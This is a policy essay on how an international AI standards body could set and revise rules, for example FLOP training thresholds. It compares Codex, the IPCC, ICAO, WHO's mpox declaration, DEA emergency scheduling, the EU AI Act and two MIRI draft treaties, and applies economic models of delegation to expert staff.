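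International food standards come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies set up in the 1960s. For drug residues in meat, a committee of independent scientists estimates how much of the substance people can safely eat. A second committee, made up of government delegates, turns the estimate into a proposed limit. Drafts go through as many as eight steps, with two rounds of comments from governments. The Commission, in which every member state has a vote, then adopts the limit by consensus if possible and otherwise by simple majority.

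Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. In 2004 the scientists concluded that people could safely consume up to one microgram per kilogram of body weight a day, and recommended limits for meat. In 2008 the limits reached the last step before adoption, where they stayed for four years because governments could not agree. In July 2012 the Commission adopted them by 69 votes to 67, with 7 abstentions.

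The United States and other meat exporters wanted the limits, while the European Union, China and Russia opposed them. The opposition was partly scientific. The European Food Safety Authority had reviewed the same evidence in 2009 and found it too weak to establish any safe intake, partly because the only human study involved six men. The Codex scientists had considered that study good enough with a safety margin. The two groups differed over how much evidence of safety people are entitled to before they eat something, which is another instance of the problem of inductive risk. Many European governments also objected to giving healthy animals drugs just to make them grow, an objection that residue studies could not resolve.

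Codex limits are voluntary, but under World Trade Organization rules an import rule that follows them is presumed lawful, while a country with a stricter rule may have to defend it with a risk assessment. The vote still changed little for the main opponents. The EU and China kept their bans, and Russia stopped importing American beef and pork over the drug in early 2013. An AI council that adopted a cut-off by two votes, with the United States or China opposed, could expect much the same result.

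### When governments edit the finding

Governments in all four systems vote on a rule, whereas those in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) approve a description of the evidence. Scientists write the IPCC's long reports, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence. The scientists attend the session and can reject wording that contradicts the underlying chapters.

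In *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (2016), Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts of the summaries with the final versions. They found that government review usually lengthened the summaries, by 17% to 53% in recent reports. In the one summary they followed through every stage, its authors made most of the changes before the final meeting, in response to written comments. The changes at the meeting mostly added examples, policy relevance and nuance. Text shrank where the subject was politically sensitive and delegations could not agree. In 2014, for instance, governments removed figures that grouped countries by income from the summary on cutting emissions, though the figures stayed in the full report.

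These findings suggest that governments rarely make a summary false when they approve it, but they can remove whatever embarrasses a member. An AI body would face this problem constantly, because a table of failed safety tests would mostly list systems from the United States or China. Publishing the staff's full results separately, as the IPCC does with its chapters, would limit the damage.

Other objections to copying the IPCC concern the state of AI research. The literature review *International AI Institutions* cites Roberts's argument that almost two decades of multilateral climate assessments preceded the IPCC, and that AI governance has no such foundation. It also cites Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who point out that climate scientists have rich data, while researchers who study digital technologies often cannot access the data they need.

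Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed a way to keep government approval without requiring consensus. They advised the UN to pair an expert committee with a council of 40 member states. The experts' text would be the default. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would take two-thirds of the council. The experts' working groups could publish preliminary reports without government approval.

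A government that disliked a finding would therefore need 26 allies to change it, whereas at the IPCC one government can block a finding alone. But 14 states could still reject the whole annual report, because the council would have to approve it by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus. The General Assembly set up its panel without such a council.

### Compliance through market access

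None of these organisations can force a state to comply. Aviation standards work largely because countries use them to decide whose planes and pilots to let in. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet ICAO standards and can bar the airlines of those that do not. China accepts foreign crew licences only if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives both examples and proposes an AI regime built on the same incentive. It cites research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that those enforced through trade or finance did better.

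Their International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies. It would develop minimum standards with national regulators and firms, and check whether each country had written them into law and could enforce them. In one version, countries would license any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse imports of products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling chips to those countries. National regulators would carry out inspections, so governments would not have to show their companies' secrets to foreign officials. Small countries without their own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them.

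Trager and colleagues also suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Treaties often fail because punishing an offender also hurts the countries that impose the punishment, so each government hopes another will do it. If every certified country already has the restriction in its law, punishment is automatic, and governments would have to cooperate to avoid it. But if one large market left, a series of others could follow.

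The proposal leaves the procedure for adopting standards to the founding negotiations. It lists ways to satisfy powerful states, such as weighted votes or reserved seats for those with the most advanced AI industries, and warns that too much conflict in the governing bodies would paralyse the organisation. The staff would have the most influence later, when countries are assessed against the standard. Whoever decides that a country falls short can deprive its companies of their foreign customers, even without having helped write the standard. Governments would probably want to control that decision at least as closely as the standard's text.

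It is doubtful that the threat would work against the United States. In aviation, a country that loses access to American airports suffers more than the United States does, and many countries that might refuse American AI products depend on them. Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. Such standards also age quickly. Trager and colleagues wrote in 2023 that regulators would have to adjust the FLOP figure over time, and the largest training runs now use more than ten times 10^24 FLOP.

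### Delay, dilution and opt-outs

ICAO's own papers contain some of the best evidence of what goes wrong when governments adopt every standard. Its Council told the 2022 Assembly that developing standards on time was becoming "ever more challenging" as technology accelerated, and that the organisation lacked experienced experts. Another paper for that Assembly contended that ICAO's processes had not changed since the early 1950s, except that states now got longer to comply. States can also be slow to apply a standard after it is adopted. A further paper submitted to ICAO describes cases where governments and companies could not meet application dates, a problem that a faster vote would not have solved.

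Some of the delay is deliberate. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* (2013) contains a draft resolution that would limit each annex to one change per calendar year, to keep national rules stable. Standards should consist of "broad, mature and stable provisions". Hardly any tests of frontier models are mature or stable, so an AI body that took this advice would adopt general duties and leave others to set the specific numbers.

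Broad wording also makes standards easier to agree on but less precise. According to the same paper, states find standards that describe a result harder to interpret than those that describe a method. An AI standard that required developers to keep the risk of cyberattacks "acceptably low" might pass unanimously and still let every country choose its own cut-off.

Opt-outs do the most harm when nobody knows about them. In 2013 ICAO's Council called the notification of differences "far from satisfactory". For some amendments, ICAO published the differences that states had notified an average of 22 months after the amendments began to apply, with a range of 8 to 45 months. Just over half of the states in its audits had no formal training programme for the staff responsible. ICAO has since encouraged states to file differences electronically. Other countries can at least refuse a plane from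 a state whose exemptions they know, but a model that a developer releases openly in a state with an undisclosed exemption would be on computers elsewhere the same day.

Despite these costs, governments with little else in common have stayed in the system. American, Chinese and Russian nominees work on the same commission, probably in part because governments can opt out of standards. The Trump administration rejects a global regulator for AI, but it belongs to an organisation whose standards it can decline one at a time.

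### An aviation model for AI

In November 2026 supporters of an "ICAO for AI" set out a fuller case for copying the 1944 settlement. At the conference in Chicago, the United States wanted open competition in the air, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never resolved that dispute, and countries have since negotiated landing rights mostly in bilateral deals. The delegates did agree on weather reports, air traffic control and pilot licences. The supporters want to divide AI issues in the same way, with a body open to all countries making technical rules compatible and smaller groups bargaining over export controls and access to chips.

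They also admire how aviation learns from accidents. Investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts, so pilots and airlines can report mistakes without fear that their reports will be used against them, though regulators still punish gross negligence. Similar protection might lead AI developers to report dangerous incidents more often. The staff of an international body could run such a system with little political supervision, since a shared vocabulary for incidents doesn't reduce anyone's sales.

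This division is much harder to keep for capability thresholds. No delegation in Chicago stood to gain from incompatible weather reports, but setting a cut-off that keeps a model off the market decides a commercial dispute as well as a safety rule. The Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft. Trager and colleagues similarly limit the scope to civilian AI, so a model built under direct military authority would fall outside the standard even if it completed every attack in the test.

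## Staff decide first and governments can overturn

When the International Civil Aviation Organization banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft in 2016, its Council voted almost six weeks before the ban took effect. Two draft treaties on advanced AI would instead let the head of the technical staff change a limit on AI training immediately, before governments vote. The change would expire after thirty days unless governments approved it.

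No government has adopted either text. They are useful because they set out who votes, what majority is needed and what happens if nobody votes. The 2026 calls for an international body leave these rules open.

### Two drafts with one emergency clause

Both drafts come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The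 drafts share much of their wording but give governments very different powers over the staff.

Each draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and has the staff monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Frontier training runs already exceed that limit, so either treaty would stop frontier development. This goes much further than the standards discussed so far, and Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for such an agreement. A body with less restrictive aims could still copy the voting procedure.

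If "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP threshold, the size above which owners must place chip clusters in monitored facilities, and the boundary of restricted research, meaning work on AI methods and hardware that the treaty controls or bans. The cluster threshold is initially the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. These changes are provisional and limited to thirty days.

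In both drafts, the political organ is the Executive Council. ISIA's council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. The coalition draft's council would start with two members, the United States and China. It could take positive decisions only by consensus, and either member could veto a staff decision.

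Scher and colleagues want to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training starts. They use a FLOP threshold instead and expect it to need correction, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power each year. If the staff had to wait for a treaty amendment for each correction, the threshold would soon be too high.

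### Thirty days after a halved limit

Suppose the staff discover that a new training method needs only about half the permitted computing power to produce abilities that used to require all of it. The Director-General halves the threshold from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. An American developer is ten days into a run that will use 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which was legal when it started. On 1,000 H100 chips working at half their theoretical speed, the whole run takes about 19 days, so it would cross the new threshold less than two days after the change.

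Under both drafts, a government that discovers a run above the threshold must report it and halt it, even if it is already under way. The run may resume only with the staff's approval. On a strict reading, the United States would have to stop this run by day 2. But neither draft has a specific rule for a run that was legal when it began. The developer would probably argue that a limit cannot apply to a project that started before it, and someone would have to settle the dispute within hours.

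Under the ISIA draft, the council first seeks consensus. If it hasn't reached one after 24 hours, it votes, and the change stands if a majority of the members present and voting support it. The draft does not specify when the 24 hours begin, so the vote could come on day 1 or just before day 30. At least ten of the 15 members must attend. If everyone present votes, keeping the change takes six votes at a meeting of ten and eight at a meeting of 15. Abstentions don't count, so if five members at a meeting of ten abstained, three votes would be enough.

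If a majority of the council votes in favour, the limit of 5 × 10^23 stays in force until someone changes it again. If the vote is tied or a majority is against, the limit is rejected. It is unclear whether the old limit would then return immediately, because the draft also provides that emergency changes last thirty days. The developer might be able to resume the run on day 2, or might have to wait until day 31.

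A flaw in the attendance rule could matter more. It lets a minority of governments defeat a change by staying away. With nine governments in favour of the change and six against, the staff win if all of them attend. But if the six opponents stay away, the council is one member short of a quorum and cannot vote, so the old limit returns after thirty days.

The process is simpler under the coalition draft, and worse for the staff. The United States could veto the change on day 1, and the developer would carry on. In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues explain that the structure allows rapid decisions, "though these decisions must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". If neither government vetoes the change, the new limit holds until day 30 and then needs the approval of both. A government that didn't want to be seen vetoing a safety measure could withhold its approval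 instead, although its developers would then face a thirty-day delay.

Scher and colleagues present the consensus requirement as a protection against pressure to relax the limits. It does provide that protection, but because neither country could permanently raise or lower the threshold without the other's agreement, it also lets one country block a permanent tightening. When new methods make a given amount of computing power more dangerous, leaving the threshold unchanged effectively relaxes the limit.

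### If silence kept the change

A charter could reverse the default, so that a change by the staff stands unless the council votes to cancel it. The table is based on the assumptions that a majority of those voting on ISIA's council could cancel a change and that the United States and China would each keep their veto.

| What governments do by day 30 | Change lapses unless approved | Change stands unless cancelled |
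|---|---|---|
| ISIA: all 15 vote, at least eight for the change | New limit stays | New limit stays |
| ISIA: all 15 vote, at least eight against | Old limit returns | Old limit returns |
| ISIA: seven for, seven against, one abstains | Old limit returns | New limit stays |
| ISIA: nine supporters attend, six opponents stay away | Old limit returns | New limit stays |
| US and China: one approves, the other does nothing | Old limit returns | New limit stays |
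| US and China: one vetoes | Old limit returns | Old limit returns |

The default rule makes no difference when a clear majority turns up and votes. But reversing it would mean that a boycott helped the supporters of a change instead of its opponents. If nine governments wanted to cancel a change, the six that supported it could boycott the meeting, deny it a quorum and keep the new limit in force. Dropping the attendance requirement for these votes would stop either side from blocking a decision by staying away.

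On a two-member council, the veto matters more than the default, because reversing the default would help only when a government was unwilling to object openly. To protect the staff's changes from an open objection, a charter would have to require both countries to agree before cancelling one. China could then keep in force a limit that hurt mainly American companies, and it is hard to imagine the United States signing a treaty that allowed this. On a larger council, drafters can adjust the protection by setting the number of votes needed to cancel a change. If it took two-thirds of 15 votes, for instance, six governments could save a change that the other nine opposed.

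The argument for letting the change stand is that a limit that is too loose may allow a model that nobody can recall, whereas one that is too strict delays a training run. But this argument depends on the staff usually being right about the danger. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that "overzealous actors" might impose misguided restrictions with little or no benefit, and give this as a reason for careful review. A limit that stayed in force because governments were too divided to cancel it would also have less legitimacy than one that a majority had approved.

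The coalition draft is inconsistent about its default for non-emergency changes. Article III allows the technical body to propose them, and proposals without consensus fail. Article XIV lets the body make many of the same changes itself, subject to a veto. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) follows the second version. On that reading, the staff would have more lasting power when there is no emergency, because an ordinary change would stand for as long as nobody vetoed it, while an emergency change would lapse after thirty days of silence.

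The drafts also differ on what happens when the staff do not respond. Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, a developer's government must report a planned run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to the agency. If the staff do not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved, although they can extend the period as often as they like by giving notice. Scher and colleagues dropped this rule and instead require American and Chinese inspectors at the site to both approve the run in writing before it starts. Under their version, an overworked staff would delay runs instead of letting them through by default, as the first rule would allow.

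### What the emergency clause leaves open

The ISIA text says that its drafters are neither policymakers nor experts in international law, and that they expect negotiators to rework it. The gaps in its emergency clause still matter, because anyone who copies the idea will have to fill them.

The clause covers "time-sensitive changes" that raise or lower thresholds. Its purpose suggests it is meant for tightening limits, but a Director-General could also find a security reason to loosen one. After a wave of cyberattacks, for example, defenders might ask to train a larger model that finds weaknesses faster. Doubling the threshold to 2 × 10^24 FLOP for thirty days would be enough, since 2,000 H100 chips at half speed could complete a run of that size in about 23 days.

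The larger model would still exist when the old limit returned, and Article III doesn't require anyone to delete it. Once a mistaken tightening lapses, the only lasting harm is the delay, but a mistaken loosening can have permanent effects. A charter should therefore probably let staff tighten limits on their own but make them ask before loosening any.

The ISIA draft already requires a two-thirds vote of the council to grant exceptions for particular uses, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. It would be odd if the Director-General needed a vote to permit one large medical model but could raise the threshold for everyone without one.

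Neither draft prevents the Director-General from reissuing a change that has lapsed. On day 31 the staff could halve the threshold again, or set it at 5.1 × 10^23 and call it a new decision. This would achieve little under the coalition draft, because a government that objected could veto the second change as quickly as the first. The ISIA council would find it harder to stop the staff, because a simple majority can reject each change but dismissing the Director-General takes two-thirds. With eight governments against the new limit and seven in favour, the staff could reissue it indefinitely. Requiring new evidence or a prior vote before the same change is reissued would prevent this.

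The staff might not need to reissue a halved threshold after it lapses. Both drafts let them pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, when monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, and the pause lasts until they consider it safe to continue. The Director-General could therefore pause every run above 5 × 10^23 FLOP and get nearly the same result without a time limit. The United States or China could veto such a pause under the coalition draft. ISIA's council has general supervision of the staff, but the draft gives it no specific procedure for lifting a pause.

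The drafts also leave unclear who judges whether there is a security risk. The Director-General presumably judges first, since he or she implements the change. The clause does not define the risk or require written reasons or consultation. The dispute procedure is little help because it covers complaints by one member state about another. It would also be too slow for the developer whose run crosses the limit on day 2, since it allows 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it.

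The council reviews the change by voting on whether to keep the new limit, so members could think the Director-General had exaggerated the danger and still vote for the limit because they liked it. They might also know too little to judge the danger. Under both drafts, the staff test models to see whether the thresholds need revision, and they may give governments only a summary of the results. The Director-General can release the details when doing so may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A government with only a summary and 24 hours will find it hard to dispute the staff's findings.

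### The mpox declaration of 2022

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a procedure for the kind of judgement that the AI drafts leave to one official. Under the International Health Regulations, its Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern. The Regulations set out criteria for this decision and require the Director-General to consult an emergency committee of outside experts. The committee's advice is not binding, and governments have no vote.

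The committee first met to discuss mpox, then called monkeypox, on 23 June 2022. It advised against declaring an emergency, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, agreed, according to WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022). By 20 July, 72 countries had reported 14,533 cases that year, five of them fatal. The next day, 15 of the committee's 16 members met again but could not reach a consensus (WHO, 2022). Nine opposed declaring an emergency and six favoured it, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Declares Global Public Health Emergency Over Monkeypox Virus Outbreak* (2022).

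Tedros declared the emergency on 23 July anyway. DW's *Monkeypox* (2022) noted that no head of the organisation had done this before without the committee's agreement. His staff had not raised their risk estimate since June and still considered the risk moderate worldwide and high only in Europe. He argued that the virus had spread quickly through new modes of transmission "about which we understand too little". He treated ignorance as a reason to act, while most of the committee wanted stronger grounds. This was the problem of inductive risk again, and the Regulations resolved it by giving one person the final decision.

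Later events gave his decision some support. On 20 October the committee agreed by consensus that the outbreak still met the criteria for an emergency, according to WHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022). Continuing an emergency is an easier decision than starting one, so this does not prove that the nine were wrong in July. Weekly cases peaked in August, and Tedros ended the emergency on 11 May 2023. It is hard to tell how much the declaration contributed to the decline, because people at risk were also changing their behaviour and getting vaccinated.

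Governments can accept this much discretion partly because the declaration obliges them to do very little. The temporary recommendations that come with it are only advice. In July 2022 Tedros recommended that countries trace the contacts of infected people and that anyone with symptoms avoid travelling, but he could not require governments to act on either recommendation. The head of ISIA, by contrast, could make a training run unlawful in every member state, which limits WHO's value as a precedent for fast decisions by staff.

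The WHO procedure is still a good model in two respects. First, the Director-General must consult outside experts, which creates a record of any disagreement. Governments therefore knew in July 2022 that most of the committee had opposed the decision. An AI charter could require staff to consult experts within a day or two of an emergency change, without making them wait for the advice before acting. Second, temporary recommendations under the Regulations expire after three months, and the Director-General can renew them only until the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration, so governments eventually have to take over.

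### A temporary ban with legal force

American drug law is closer to the AI drafts, because an agency can impose a binding restriction first and the permanent decision comes later. If a new drug poses an imminent hazard to public safety, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can temporarily place it in the most restricted legal category. The order lasts two years, and the agency can extend it for a third. The agency can use this power only to restrict drugs, not to legalize banned ones.

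In February 2018 the DEA used its emergency power to ban drugs temporarily on all substances closely related to the synthetic opioid fentanyl that were not already covered by law. Congress extended the ban before it was due to expire in 2020, extended it several more times, and made it permanent in July 2025. Some researchers and civil liberties groups objected that the category was so broad that it included harmless or even useful substances. But because the ban was already in force, members of Congress had to decide whether to let a drug become legal again rather than whether to ban it in the first place, and few politicians want to be responsible for legalizing one.

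A provisional decision on AI could change the question in the same way. On day 0, a council asked to halve the threshold would be considering a new burden on developers. By day 30, the lower threshold would be the existing rule, and letting it lapse would mean allowing training runs that the staff had called dangerous. The staff therefore gain influence by acting first, even if the default rule is against them. The effect would probably be weaker, though, because thirty days is much shorter than two years and developers would have had little time to adapt to the new limit.

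### The European Union's 10^25 threshold

The European Union already has a legal procedure for changing a FLOP threshold, under which a change takes effect if governments don't object. The AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning that its effects could spread widely across the EU. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can raise or lower the threshold to keep up with technology.

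The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. It then sends the new figure to the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers. The figure takes effect if neither objects within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. Parliament can object only with a majority of all its members (361 of 720), however few attend. The Council needs a qualified majority, which requires more than half of the governments. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to change the figure.

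The AI Act's procedure is slower than the provisional decisions in the two draft treaties, because the new figure has no force during the waiting period. If the Commission halved the threshold on day 0, a developer could train under the old one for at least three months. But the new figure would not lapse on day 30, as a provisional one could, even if ministers were busy or divided. The Commission is also more political than the staff of an international agency. Its technical experts work in the AI Office, but the commissioners who adopt the new figure are mostly former ministers and other politicians.

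The Commission kept the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations when it published guidelines for developers of general-purpose models in July 2025. By then several companies had trained models above it, so it covered more models than when legislators chose it in 2023. That increase might be a reason to raise the threshold, but better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they make models below it more capable.

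The Commission can avoid this dilemma by judging models individually. It may decide that a model below 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above that threshold. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that it does not pose such risk. The threshold therefore determines who has to make the case, and an error in setting it does less damage than it would in a treaty that bans everything above a number.

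A scientific panel of independent experts can start this process. If it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the stricter category, it can send the Commission a qualified alert explaining why. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or place it in the stricter category, but it doesn't have to, so the panel can only recommend.

The Commission issued rules for the panel in March 2025 and invited applications for 60 places that June. Under the original timetable, its powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2026. European experience can help drafters word a charter, but it is too recent to show whether politicians would accept a corrected threshold that cost a large company money.

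## When letting experts decide beats taking their advice

Governments that set up an AI body will know less about frontier models than its staff do, and the staff may want stricter standards than governments would choose. Economists have studied such problems since the 1970s. They compare a leader who asks a better-informed but biased expert for advice with one who lets the expert decide. In the simplest model, letting the expert decide is better unless the bias is large, and letting the expert decide within limits is better still.

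Leaders can do better by letting experts decide than by taking their advice, even though leaders can always ignore advice. Experts who expect leaders to correct for their bias have a reason to exaggerate, and leaders learn less from exaggerated reports.

### Strictness on a scale from 0 to 1

Suppose a safety standard can have any strictness from 0 (no restrictions) to 1 (a complete ban). Let θ (theta) be the strictness that leaders would choose if they knew how dangerous the models were. Leaders know only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The staff know θ exactly but would always prefer θ + b, where b is their bias. They might lean towards strictness because the public would blame them for a disaster but not for a product that never reached the market.

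If the standard ends up at y, the leaders' loss is

(y − θ)²

A standard that is twice as far from the right one therefore causes four times the loss. Leaders who ignore the staff do best to choose 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the staff decide freely, they always choose a standard that is too strict by b, so the loss is b².

### Why advice loses information

Suppose b is 0.05 and θ is 0.40, so the staff want a standard of 0.45. If leaders adopted whatever figure the staff reported, the staff would report 0.45. Leaders would learn to subtract 0.05, the staff would start reporting 0.50 to compensate, and soon leaders could not believe any exact figure.

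*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that experts can credibly reveal only which of several ranges θ falls in. With a bias of 0.05, there are at most three ranges: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47 and 0.47 to 1. Leaders choose the middle of the range that the staff report, so the standard is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. When θ is 0.40, the staff want a standard of 0.45. Truthfully reporting the middle range gets them 0.30, while claiming the top range would get them 0.73, which is further from what they want, so they have no reason to lie.

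The top range is the widest because that is where leaders have most reason to suspect exaggeration. In general, the number of ranges N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, and the average loss from advice is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what the loss would be if all the ranges were equally wide, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal widths. Once b reaches 0.25, only one range is left, so advice is worthless.

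### Letting staff decide up to a cap

Leaders can also let the staff choose any standard up to a cap of 1 − b. If the bias b is 0.05, the cap is 0.95, and the staff choose it whenever θ is above 0.90. Leaders who see them choose 0.95 can infer that θ is between 0.90 and 1, and with that information they would have chosen 0.95 themselves.

The loss is b² when the cap does not bind, which happens with probability 1 − 2b. When it binds, the average loss is only b²/3. Altogether, for any b below one half, the loss is

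(1 − 2b)b² + 2b(b²/3) = b² − 4b³/3

| Staff bias b | Ranges in the advice | Loss from advice | Loss if staff decide freely | Loss if staff decide up to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 (cap 0.95) |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 (cap 0.80) |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 (cap 0.70) |

When the bias is small, the leaders' loss is more than six times as large if they take the staff's advice as it is if they let the staff decide. Letting the staff decide is still better at a bias of 0.2, where the staff want a standard stricter than the leaders' by a fifth of the whole scale. At 0.3, letting them decide freely is slightly worse than ignoring them, but letting them decide under the cap is worthwhile.

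Free delegation and advice serve leaders equally well at a bias of about 0.289, which is also the standard deviation of θ, a common measure of leaders' uncertainty. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that leaders should delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to their own uncertainty. The less ministers understand about frontier models, the more bias they should accept in the staff.

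*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proves that no binding rule leaders could set in this model does better than the cap, even one that picks some outcomes by lottery. With other distributions of θ, a simple range is not always best, but *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that it is when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

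Better procedures for giving advice help surprisingly little. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) found that leaders can learn more if messages sometimes get garbled, because the staff then gain less from exaggerating. A neutral mediator could add this noise deliberately. But Goltsman and colleagues calculated that even with the best mediator, the loss is b(1 − b)/3, where b is the staff's bias. When b is 0.2, the loss is 0.053, compared with 0.061 for ordinary advice and 0.029 for delegation with a cap.

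The averages also don't show whether the standard is too loose or too strict. With a bias of 0.05, advice can leave the standard 0.27 too loose when the danger is greatest, because leaders choose 0.73 for everything in the top range. Under the cap, the standard is never more than 0.05 too loose. The model treats a standard that is too loose as no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount. Governments that fear an irreversible accident would consider a loose standard worse, so they would have even more reason to let strict staff decide.

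A charter could cap how far the staff may move a number on their own. They might be allowed to halve a FLOP threshold, for example, but need a vote to cut it further. The emergency clause in the two draft treaties limits how long a change lasts but not how large it is.

### Vetoes and yes-or-no decisions

Dessein also found that leaders usually make themselves worse off by keeping a veto, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Suppose the existing standard is 0.40, θ is 0.43 and the staff's bias is 0.05. The staff would like 0.48. If they propose it, leaders will infer that θ is 0.43 and veto the change, because 0.40 is closer to 0.43 than 0.48 is, so the staff have a reason to propose 0.52 instead. Leaders who took this at face value would infer that θ is 0.47, accept, and end up with a standard 0.09 too strict. Once leaders realise that the staff exaggerate, they can no longer tell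 from a proposal what θ is.

The vote on whether to keep an emergency change beyond its thirty days is a veto of this kind. It may be more useful than the veto in the example, where leaders learn nothing between the proposal and their decision, because governments could ask other experts to check the staff's evidence before voting.

The choice between advice and delegation can also matter less when a decision has only two outcomes, such as whether a developer may sell a particular AI model. *Accept or Reject* models this kind of decision and finds that both produce the same result if the leader has no independent information. Strict staff would recommend holding back some acceptable AI models along with the dangerous ones, but a leader who knew nothing else would still follow the recommendation if that was better on average than ignoring it. The formal right to decide would therefore matter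 more for setting the threshold than for judging whether a particular AI model has crossed it.

### Who bothers to find out

So far we have assumed that the staff know θ without having to work for it. Real staff have to design and run tests, and they will put more effort into this if the results affect the decision.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, made this the main argument for delegation. In their model, leaders and staff each try to find out which of several options is best for them. Let E be the probability that leaders succeed and e the probability that the staff do. If both choose the option that suits leaders best, leaders get a benefit of B. If the staff's favourite prevails, leaders get a fraction α of it. Leaders who keep the right to decide can expect, before subtracting the cost of their own research,

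EB + (1 − E)eαB

Uninformed leaders approve what the staff propose, which gives the staff real authority.

Suppose that B is 1, α is 0.8, leaders succeed 40% of the time, and the staff succeed 50% of the time. Leaders can expect a benefit of 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.64. If they give the staff the right to decide and nobody's effort changes, their benefit falls to 0.60. But the staff now have more reason to investigate, because informed leaders can no longer overrule them. If the staff's success rate rises above 60%, leaders gain from giving up control.

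Aghion and Tirole also found that staff gain real authority when leaders are overloaded or when several superiors must agree before they can intervene. A council of ministers that meets a few times a year would have both problems. Its staff might then work nearly as hard as if they had the formal right to decide. Formal control can also reduce communication, because staff whose aims differ sharply from their leaders' may fear how the leaders would use the information.

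Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, looked for the best limits on staff who must put in effort to learn the truth. A cap is still useful, but if the bias is small, leaders should also forbid a band of standards around the one staff would choose without doing research. With a bias of 0.05, uninformed staff would choose 0.55. If the charter ruled out, for example, everything from 0.50 to 0.60, staff who had not run the tests would have to pick a standard they liked less, which gives them a reason to run the tests.

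Governments would find it hard to defend a ban on the most reasonable-looking standards, especially when 0.55 turned out to be right. They could penalise staff for staying uninformed in a more acceptable way by letting a limit lapse unless the staff renewed it with fresh test results. Ball and Gao also found that leaders sometimes prefer slightly biased staff to unbiased staff, because the forbidden band can then surround the staff's favourite standard instead of the leaders' own, which harms the leaders less.

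Delegation can also lead staff to study the wrong things. In a model by Deimen and Szalay (2017), later published as *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, experts choose what to investigate. Experts who can make the decision gather information that serves their own goals. Those who can only advise know that leaders will discount one-sided information, so under some conditions they gather information that is equally useful to themselves and the leaders. In those cases, leaders do better by taking advice than by delegating.

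An AI body's staff, if they had the power to set a threshold, might well study cyberattacks thoroughly and pay little attention to the hospitals and small firms that would lose a useful model. They might examine both if they had to persuade governments. A charter could address this directly by requiring the staff to publish an estimate of the costs whenever they impose a stricter standard.

### Does an AI body fit the assumptions?

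Leaders in the basic model know the size of the staff's bias. Governments founding an AI body would have to guess it, and uncertainty makes free delegation riskier. If b were equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the average loss would be 0.08, compared with 0.04 if b were known to be 0.2. A loss of 0.08 is almost as bad as deciding without any information.

The direction of the bias may be unclear too. Staff recruited from AI companies might prefer looser standards, and then a cap on strictness would be useless. But drafters who can estimate the size of the bias, b, can limit staff to a range from b to 1 − b, which works equally well for either direction. A floor at 0.2 doesn't constrain staff who want the standard stricter by 0.2, because they would never choose anything lower, and a cap at 0.8 likewise doesn't constrain staff who want it looser by 0.2.

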